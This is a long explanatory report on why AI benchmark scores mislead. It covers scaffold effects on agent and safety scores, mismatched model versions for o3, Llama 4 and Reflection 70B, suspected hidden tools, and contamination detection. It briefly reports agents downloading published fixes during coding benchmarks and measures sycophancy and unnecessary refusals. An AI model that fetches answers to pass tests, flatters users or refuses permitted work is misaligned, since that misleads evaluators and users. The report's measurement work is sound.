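| Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2 | 56% (ReAct) | 84% (planner, actor and rater) | 28 | Starace |

The gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in Scale AI's scaffold. But Zhang and colleagues took these figures from Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, and they list the runtime environment among the things that changed. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Pro, a later Claude model scored 14 points higher with open access to the web and the project's history. If Opus 4.5 had different access in the two runs, part of its gain could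 come from finding published fixes.

Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It also says that scaffolds matter especially for weaker models. The small gain for Gemini 3 Pro is consistent with this, but that evidence comes from one model from one company, and the developers themselves reported the higher scores in those rows.

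The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared a generalist scaffold, which uses the same prompts and tools for every benchmark, with specialised ones. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Agent, which has commands designed for editing code, did better than the generalist scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons. Another specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of those 24 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard that adopted either as its standard would favour one company.

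Starace's study, from June 2026, is more tightly controlled. It covers five models and 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each question three times in each scaffold. The baseline scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another gives the model separate roles for planning the work, carrying it out and rating the progress. A third has the model write a complete plan before executing it.

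On the harder questions, the largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study, although Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for stronger models. That figure excludes attempts lost to a fault in the software connecting to Anthropic's API, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, so the gap reflects differences in tools as well as in how the scaffolds organised the work.

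The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, which makes them easier to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the plan written first, scoring 86.0% on the harder questions, compared with 75.2% with the three roles. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with either scaffold on the easier questions, 84.3% with the three roles and 84.9% with the plan written first. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst with the plan written first, scoring 22.6% on the easier questions, about 23 points below its best result.

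### Studies that found small differences

Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen passed 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax passed 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The uncertainty range for that 8-point gap was 0 to 18 points, so a large effect is still possible.

The scaffolds differed far more in the amount of text they processed. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference came from the amount of text in each turn. Using more tokens doesn't necessarily improve the score. Vats and Golev cite a Terminal-Bench 2.0 result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

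Vats and Golev probably overestimate the cost when they suggest that 40 times the tokens means about 40 times the bill. An agent's input at each step mostly repeats the step before, and providers charge much less for text they have just processed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* accounted for these discounts in a partly different set of scaffolds. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, and under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5.

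The same paper has the strongest evidence that well-built coding scaffolds perform similarly. It ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Typically, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

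Four of the models also attempted 445 other tasks from the benchmark, enough to measure small differences. In eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. But OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it stopped when a response reached the maximum length, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks.

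### Why the results differ

Studies that found small effects mostly compared finished products, all of which let a model read files, run commands and see the results. Vats and Golev also gave their scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and written advice, which removed a usual difference between them. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a scaffold without basic protections, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard included one not designed for coding.

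A low score can also come from a poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. The format of the API calls can matter too. Epoch AI reports that the developer MiniMax found a 23-point difference on TauBench, the customer-service test, between its own API format and the one most services accept.

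Scaffolds may differ in how much access they give a model to the answers. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, before the researchers cut off the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. If only one of the scaffolds had allowed this, the comparison would have measured the leak. A scaffold can also contain test material. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team found that one of TauBench's official scaffolds included real test items among its worked examples, and dropped that scaffold's results.

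Chance can produce large gaps in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 TauBench tasks and found that the same model's score differed by up to 27 points, or four tasks, across scaffolds. Rerunning one combination with identical settings moved its score by 13 points, or two tasks.

### Dividing the variation between model and scaffold

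Zhang and colleagues give a formula for dividing the variation in a set of scores, B, among its causes. It requires every model M to run in every scaffold H:

Var(B) = Var(model averages) + Var(scaffold averages) + interaction

A model's average is its mean score across all scaffolds, and a scaffold's average is its mean across all models. The interaction is the variation that remains because some scaffolds suit some models better than others. Here is an example with two models and two scaffolds:

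| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46 | 56 | 51 |
| Model B | 44 | 46 | 45 |
| Scaffold average | 45 | 51 | 48 |

Both model averages are 3 points from the overall average of 48, so the model contributes 3² = 9 to the variance. The scaffold averages are also 3 points away, so the scaffold contributes another 9. If the two effects simply added up, model A would score 48 + 3 − 3 = 48 in scaffold 1, but it scores 46. Each of the other three scores is also 2 points away from the score expected by adding the effects, so the interaction contributes 2² = 4. The three parts add up to the total variance of 22.

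The interaction belongs to the pairing of model and scaffold, and it arises here because scaffold 2 adds 10 points to model A's score but only 2 to model B's. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold and the interaction together usually outweigh the model. They do here, by 13 to 9, but the model and the interaction together also outweigh the scaffold by 13 to 9. *MedicalHarness* adds a fourth part for differences between repeated runs. If each combination runs only once, those differences are counted as part of the interaction and exaggerate it.

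Applying the formula to the nine average scores in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment gives 0.6 for the model, 16.7 for the scaffold and 1.8 for the interaction. The scaffold therefore accounts for about 88% of the variation and the model for 3%.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reached almost the opposite result using data from public leaderboards. Bulut estimated each agent's ability from the tasks it had solved, adjusting for their difficulty, and then split the variation in ability into its sources.

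| Runs analysed | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The overlapping runs are those in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. Without this overlap, nobody can tell whether a high score comes from a good model or a good scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the 38% in the first row is unreliable. The second row is also uncertain, since the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

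The two results are compatible because each share depends on which models and scaffolds the researcher includes. Zhang and colleagues chose three models within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that differed widely. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard covers almost three years, during which models improved greatly. The model therefore matters most when choosing between an old model and a new one. The leading closed models are much closer together, so a modest scaffold effect can change their order. Bulut predicted the score of a new pairing from results for the same model and scaffold in other pairings. The average error was 4 to 7 points, which is as large as many of the gaps at the top of a leaderboard.

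### Safety benchmarks

Scaffolds can also change how safe a model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored responses. Gringras preregistered the study, recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data, to make it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

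A ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a prompt into parts for separate model calls and combines the replies, lowered the average by 7.3 points.

Much of that drop came from the format of the questions. The map-reduce scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them to separate model calls. Those calls answered an open question, and the final call had to choose an option based on their replies. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a LessWrong post on an earlier version of the results, Gringras reports that putting the options back recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. In a separate experiment, asking the same safety questions in open-ended form raised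 the scores on three benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. Part of this increase may come from the marking, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones.

The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. Under the map-reduce scaffold, the share of Claude Opus 4.6's answers that were not sycophantic fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the models shrank from 38 points to about 2, so someone who tested them only in this scaffold would think them about equally sycophantic.

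Across the study, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. These shares aren't comparable with Bulut's because they measure variation among individual answers, while Bulut's measure variation in overall ability. Gringras built the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the map-reduce result held when Gringras excluded that model.

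Three of the five preregistered predictions about the direction of an effect were wrong. For example, Gringras expected the multi-agent scaffold to cause more unnecessary refusals, but it caused fewer. A company that adds a scaffold to a model after safety testing therefore can't assume that the earlier scores still apply, or reliably guess whether they are now too high or too low.

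## What has been found behind a model's name, and what was only suspected

A tester can account for a scaffold only if its owner discloses it. Several companies have published scores from a different model or configuration than the one users received under the same name, and have admitted many of the facts. The evidence that companies secretly attached tools to their models is much weaker.

### The two versions of o3

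OpenAI confirmed the clearest case. In December 2024, it invited ARC Prize to test its new model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results on 100 unpublished tasks at two settings OpenAI requested, one with 6 samples per task and the other with 1,024. The larger setting used about 172 times as much computing and cost an estimated $4,560 per task, compared with $26 for the smaller one. People had solved such tasks for about $5 each.

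OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same set. It scored much lower, based on the first report and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version and setting | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% |

At medium effort, the released model returned 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At high effort, the model answered 37 tasks, too few for a reliable score.

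OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. Unlike the preview, it could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks but said it had not trained the released model on them directly. ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public.

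Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed to the drop. The published scores isolate only the effect of extra sampling, which added about 12 points to the preview's score. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without the benchmark training.

Little about the December test was secret. ARC Prize reported the computing cost and the training at the time, and practising on a public training set is normal. But customers couldn't know that the product later sold as o3 would be a different model. Anyone who expected it to match the December scores would have overestimated it by 23 to 47 points, depending on the settings.

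### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Meta's case involved a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. An AI model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

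When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*. This rating put Maverick second on the leaderboard. Testers soon found that the Maverick available elsewhere performed differently.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. Arena also tested the version whose weights Meta had released, and it ranked 32nd. Ratings on the leaderboard are close together, so a fall of 30 places can overstate the difference in quality. Length and formatting may not explain the whole gap in rank, because the experimental version still ranked fifth when Arena adjusted for them.

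Meta had disclosed that the entry was experimental, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental", but readers weren't told that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries.

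Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained on test sets. He said the uneven quality users reported came from services that were still adjusting their installations of the model. The Arena evidence doesn't contradict his denial, since a model can be tuned to please voters without being trained on test questions.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later made a broader accusation, telling the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", which suggests that Arena wasn't the only benchmark affected. But LeCun may not have known the details first-hand. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said he'd had almost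 nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

Arena could settle the main question because Meta had published Maverick's weights. When a company enters a closed model, the leaderboard's operators can compare it only with the model the company serves through its API.

### Choosing among private versions

Meta also tested many other versions on Arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used samples of Arena contests from January to March 2025 to count the unreleased models that each company was testing under other names. It found 27 from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. Arena published scores only for models that companies released, so a company could test many versions and release the one that scored highest.

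A company that enters several equally good versions of a model and keeps only the highest rating can gain points by luck alone. If the measured ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the highest will exceed the true rating by an average of about 1.5σ for 10 versions and 2σ for 27. Singh and colleagues reported uncertainty ranges of about 21 points either way for one model, which corresponds to a σ of about 11. At that σ, the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 22 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%.

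Singh and colleagues tested the idea by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their own company, Cohere. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the uncertainty ranges overlapped. That is correct, since two identical models with this much uncertainty would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can choose which score to keep still benefits from this noise.

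The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects in *Our response* that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. Its own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as the released model collects fresh votes.

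Arena's estimate covers only luck, but versions can also differ in how well they please Arena's voters, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which received ratings of 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps companies find their best model. That's reasonable if voters want what other users want, but Maverick's experimental version suggests that a company can also tune a model specifically for the voters.

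Singh and colleagues and Arena also disagree about whether the testing was fair. Singh and colleagues say that an unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many versions, and they found no private entries from academic labs. Arena answers that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing one didn't. Most of Singh's group worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

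More entries also bring a company more of the visitors' requests, which it can use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions drawn from Arena, and a language model judges the answers. Arena therefore objects that the result is not reliable evidence about ratings from human voters, but it does show that training on Arena's requests improves performance on a closely related test.

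In reply to the criticism, Arena promised to mark a model's rating as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. This should remove most of the luck from those ratings, but readers still won't see how the rejected versions scored. Willison thought those scores would be a useful sign of how well a company builds models, and criticised Arena's first replies for ignoring the issue.

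### Added instructions, fixed budgets and model switching

Companies are known to add text to some API requests and to switch some requests between models. Willison's GPT-5 test is strong evidence of added text because anyone with API access could repeat it. The effect of these changes on scores is much less clear. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained that an added date breaks evaluations, but gave no scores with and without the date. A date probably makes no difference to an algebra problem, but it could help with a question about recent events.

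Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, warned that the safety prompts companies add to API requests, which the researchers couldn't see, might make a model less accurate in their mathematics tests.

The amount of computing a model uses may be hidden too. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, it set how much computing the model would use on each request and didn't tell developers the amount. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* argues that accuracy alone is no longer enough to compare two such systems, because one may have worked much longer on each answer.

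The best-documented cases of model switching are those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, in which requests usually go to a weaker model. If a service sent one task in 20 to a model that passes 60% of tasks, and the rest to one that passes 80%, the overall score would fall from 80% to 79%. A tester who didn't know about the switch might attribute the weaker model's failures to the stronger one.

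A company may also fail to notice that its service has changed. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account, quoted by Willison, of technical faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. A company can therefore honestly publish a benchmark score that no longer reflects the service its customers receive.

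### Reflection 70B

Reflection 70B's published scores certainly did not hold up, but the most serious accusation remains disputed. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced the model on 5 September 2024. According to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*, he described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further to correct its own mistakes, and said it scored over 99% on the school mathematics test GSM8K. He also said it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested, according to Davison in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

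Shumer had published the weights, so outsiders could test them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that the published model did worse than the original Llama model. Shumer said that the upload had gone wrong and that the published files mixed several models, then gave selected testers access to a privately hosted version. Artificial Analysis got better results from that version but couldn't confirm which model it was testing, as The Decoder (2024) reports.

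Some users believed that the private service was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In gileneo's *Report*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, users said that the service seemed to divide text into tokens as Claude does and that it handled a particular tag in an unusual way. They also said they had extracted its system message and got answers that identified it as Claude. Another participant blamed a faulty connection at OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but someone replied that OpenRouter had only forwarded requests to Shumer's private API.

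Several clues of different kinds are stronger evidence of which model is behind a service than the model's own statement that it is Claude, because models can pick up such statements from training text. But the clues come from observing the service from outside, and its operators could change it at any time.

On 10 September, Shumer apologised for getting "ahead of myself". Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* reports that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training platform, admitted that the announced scores had not been reproducible. The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) quotes Shumer's later admission that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

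Chaudhary also published his own account. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* says that Chaudhary reproduced some of the odd behaviour but denied that the service had used Claude or filtered words from its answers. He said that it ran on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to the code or servers. Nobody outside the two companies has published server records that would confirm or disprove his account.

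If Reflection had been a closed model, only the private service would have been available. Artificial Analysis would have recorded its better results, with no published weights to check them against.

### The suspected chess engine

The best-known suspicion of a hidden tool concerns chess. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues whatever text it receives. People soon found that it played chess well. *Rauno's Shortform* repeats an estimate of about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. Most other language models, including newer and more capable ones, played badly.

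In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, on low settings. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). In crescit_eundo's *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, some readers suggested that OpenAI had made the service recognise chess games and pass them to a chess engine. One pointed out that chess tests had been added to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations. Those tests would give OpenAI a motive to improve the model's chess, but they aren't evidence that it used an engine.

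Dynomight then looked for ways to make other models play chess better. Willison (2024) summarises the results in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Two changes to the prompt made GPT-4o play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One was to include three examples of a game so far and a valid next move. The other was to have the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own.

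These changes probably work because they make the task look more like the model's training text. A published chess game is an unbroken list of moves, so a model trained on many games can often continue one. A chat model receives the list inside a conversation, surrounded by instructions, and has learned to answer as an assistant. When it first writes out the game so far, its next move continues an ordinary game record.

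An earlier experiment with a related model supports this explanation. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 played much better when the prompt gave the moves so far in a single block than when it arranged the same information differently. The format of a prompt can therefore hide much of a model's skill.

Training data may explain why OpenAI's models were unusually good at chess. Willison quotes an OpenAI paper from December 2023, which says that all the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data were between players rated 1800 or higher. A model that learns to predict those players' moves will often predict good ones. The paper describes GPT-4, so it is only an inference that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from similar data.

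The strongest evidence against the engine theory had appeared a year before Dynomight's experiments. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to an online chess site and found that it made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. That alone could fit a hidden engine, but several other results do not:

- **Joke openings:** When White opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening that exposes the king early, the model copied it. This is a terrible reply, though people often play it for fun.
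- **The order of earlier moves:** Carlini gave the model identical board positions reached by either the original game or a legal but absurd sequence of moves. It did only half as well after the absurd sequences. An engine that chooses its move from the current position would do about equally well.
- **Easy puzzles:** The model solved at least one very hard puzzle but failed some trivial ones.
- **Text completion:** After an opponent castled on the king's side, written "O-O", the model once continued with "-O". This turned the move into "O-O-O", the notation for castling on the queen's side. A chess engine would have returned a move of its own.

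A language model trained on chess games explains the behaviour with fewer assumptions than a hidden engine does. The evidence doesn't strictly exclude an engine, but OpenAI would have had to make it deliberately weak, have it imitate human games, and sometimes let the language model override it.

The way later models play chess also makes it unlikely that developers routinely attach chess engines to them. *ChessBench*, an analysis credited to Claude.ai, found in July 2026 that leading models still played at novice level and made illegal moves. Only 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal when it had to work out the options itself, compared with 73% when it was given a list of legal moves, which a service with a working chess engine would hardly need.

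### Calculators and theorem provers

Hidden tools are harder to rule out in mathematics than in chess. A chess engine's moves would look unusual coming from a language model, but the right answer to a sum looks the same whether the model's weights or a calculator produced it.

In early 2024, Srivastava and colleagues tested 13 models on problems from the MATH benchmark with the numbers and other details changed. GPT-4 solved 26% of the original problems, but only 10.8% in both the original and all three changed versions. They call this relative drop the reasoning gap, and GPT-4's gap of 58% was the smallest of any model they tested. They could confirm that the open models weren't using calculators or theorem provers, which construct or check formal proofs, but they couldn't tell whether the companies' APIs were.

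A hidden calculator would distort this comparison in the model's favour. A model that had memorised a method for solving a problem but often made arithmetic mistakes would fail when the numbers changed. With a calculator, it could apply the same method to the new numbers and appear to reason better. One problem asks for the first digit of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and gives the other 18 digits. A person can solve it with a rule about divisibility by 9, but a calculator gives the answer directly.

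GPT-4's results don't show whether it had a built-in calculator. Simple calculations were the largest group among the changed problems that it solved consistently, which Srivastava and colleagues thought would fit a calculator. But simple calculations are also the problems a language model is most likely to solve without one. GPT-4's many failures on the changed problems don't rule out a calculator either, because a calculator can't help a model that sets up the problem wrongly.

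GPT-5's accuracy fell by about 17% without its tools in the *BeyondBench* experiments, so hidden tools could affect a model's score enough to matter.

The incidents involving o3, Llama 4, Reflection 70B and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced no confirmed case of a secretly attached solver. Srivastava and colleagues' question remains unanswered for closed models because no one can tell from a correct answer alone what computed it.

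## Can outsiders detect contamination without the training data?

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model saw the question in training, so researchers have looked for other signs of exposure, such as test questions to which a model assigns unusually high probability, or details that it can recite but couldn't have worked out. These methods require different levels of access to the model.

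| Method | What the tester needs | Sign of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | The test's text appears in the data |
| Likelihood | The probability of each token | The test's text is unusually probable |
| Question order | The probability of each token | The published order is more probable than shuffled ones |
| Activation probes | The weights | The model's internal activity separates test items from similar unseen ones |
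| Prompted recall | Answers only | The model supplies details it couldn't infer |
| Comparison across dates | Answers, and the date when training ended | Scores are higher on older questions |
| Altered or regenerated questions | Answers only | Scores fall when the questions change |

Most closed models allow only the last three. Some APIs return token probabilities, but major providers increasingly restrict or disable that feature, as Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026).

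### Methods that need the training data or token probabilities

Searching the training data is the most direct method, but it tends to miss reworded questions, as the published filters did in tests by Spiesberger and colleagues. The result also depends on the search settings. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the figures from two well-known analyses, of GPT-3's training data and of the public web collection C4, can't be compared directly because the analyses used different lengths of matching text and cleaned the text differently. A low overlap figure from a company therefore means little unless readers know the matching rule used to produce it.

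A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can check whether a benchmark's text is suspiciously probable, since training on a text makes it more probable. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes two common measures. Perplexity is low when the text as a whole is predictable to the model. Min-k% Prob uses only the least probable tokens, because even the most surprising words should become more predictable once the model has trained on them.

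Neither measure means much alone, because any competent model can predict some text easily. The tester has to compare the benchmark with similar text that the model wasn't trained on. Braun cites two studies that show how much the results depend on this comparison. Duan and colleagues compared text from the Pile, a public training collection, with text held out from it. Likelihood measures distinguished the two barely better than chance on models with up to 12 billion weights, probably because the models had been trained on this large collection only about once and it contained near-copies of the held-out text. Das and colleagues examined datasets on which such measures had done well. In several of them, the training texts were older than the held-out ones, and a classifier that never used the model could tell the two groups apart by topic and style.

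The question-order test does not need unseen text. A benchmark file lists its questions in some order, and a model that was not trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. Oren and colleagues proposed comparing the published order with random shuffles. If the model assigns it a higher probability than each of 99 shuffles, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. Braun considers this the most statistically careful of the methods that work without the training data. However, it detects only exposure to the file as a whole. It would miss a model trained on the same questions reworded, in another format or scattered across web pages.

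### Combining weak evidence from many questions

A single question carries little evidence, so newer methods combine the evidence from a whole benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** computes several likelihood measures for each item, learns how to combine them, and tests whether the benchmark looks more familiar to the model than unseen items of the same kind.
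- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** is for testers who have no such unseen items. A language model writes substitutes for them.
- **CoDeC** measures whether showing the model another item from the benchmark makes an item more predictable. Examples usually help with unfamiliar material because they reveal its style and format. With memorised material they add little and can disturb recall. The contamination score is the share of items that become less predictable.

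Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. One experiment shows how the methods fail. It tested each method on four sizes of the open model Pythia, using four parts of the Pile. Pythia had trained on one portion of each part but not on another, which gave 32 tests per method, half of them on text the model had seen.

| Method | Correct decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | Missed the training on one collection of web pages, for all four models |
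| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | Classified all the text as seen |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | Missed all the training and raised four false alarms |

In Zarzecki and colleagues' test, CoDeC did no better than a rule that always answers "seen". Its developers, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), had reported an AUC of 99.9% in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would give 50%. The two findings are compatible because the developers' unseen datasets came out after the models' training had ended and differed from the training text in many ways, while Zarzecki and colleagues took seen and unseen text from the same sources.

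Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, because closely related data can have the same effect. When they trained a model on part of MMLU, its score also rose on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because many benchmarks come with a practice set that developers may use, and CoDeC can't reliably tell whether a model trained on that set or on the test itself.

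LLM Dataset Inference can give a false positive for a related reason: the practice questions may differ from the test questions in style or topic, and that difference can look like evidence of training. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend the method only when the tester has unseen questions that closely match the benchmark. Few benchmarks have such a set, though GSM1k provides one for GSM8K. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a clear record of the training data is still more reliable than any of the three methods.

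### Probing the weights

A tester who has the weights can examine a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to use these activations to tell seen texts from unseen ones. Liu and colleagues, whose work Braun discusses, reported an AUC of 69.8% for a probe on a dataset of Wikipedia texts, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. But the seen and unseen texts came from different periods, so the probe could have relied on differences in topic. On models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, with seen and unseen items from the same dataset, the probe's AUC was only 54.0% and 51.9%.

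Braun tried to correct for such differences. The corrected method uses activations from before the model processes the answer, because later activations may show only that the model can identify the answer as correct, which a capable model can do without prior exposure. It also subtracts an estimate of how well a probe could separate the two sets using surface features alone.

That estimate was very unstable. The most promising result had a p-value of 0.0075, which chance would rarely produce. After Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745, too high to count as a detection. The method found no contamination even in the deliberately contaminated models, so having the weights doesn't yet guarantee a working test.

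### Asking a closed model to recite

A tester who can only send questions and read answers can ask the model to recite parts of the benchmark. The best requests are for details that nobody could work out from the question. Deng and colleagues, for example, hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. A question has many plausible wrong answers, so an exact match is good evidence of exposure. OpenAI found similar evidence when it probed SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment.

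Asking a model to complete a benchmark question can raise a false alarm if the tester supplies most of the question, because the rest may follow from grammar or common phrasing. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a paper on errors in such tests, cites work by Liu and colleagues on models that complete text word for word without having explicitly trained on it. A model might do this after training on near-copies. Whether it trained on the exact text or a near-copy matters in a copyright dispute, but less in a benchmark audit, because a near-copy of a question can give away the answer just as well.

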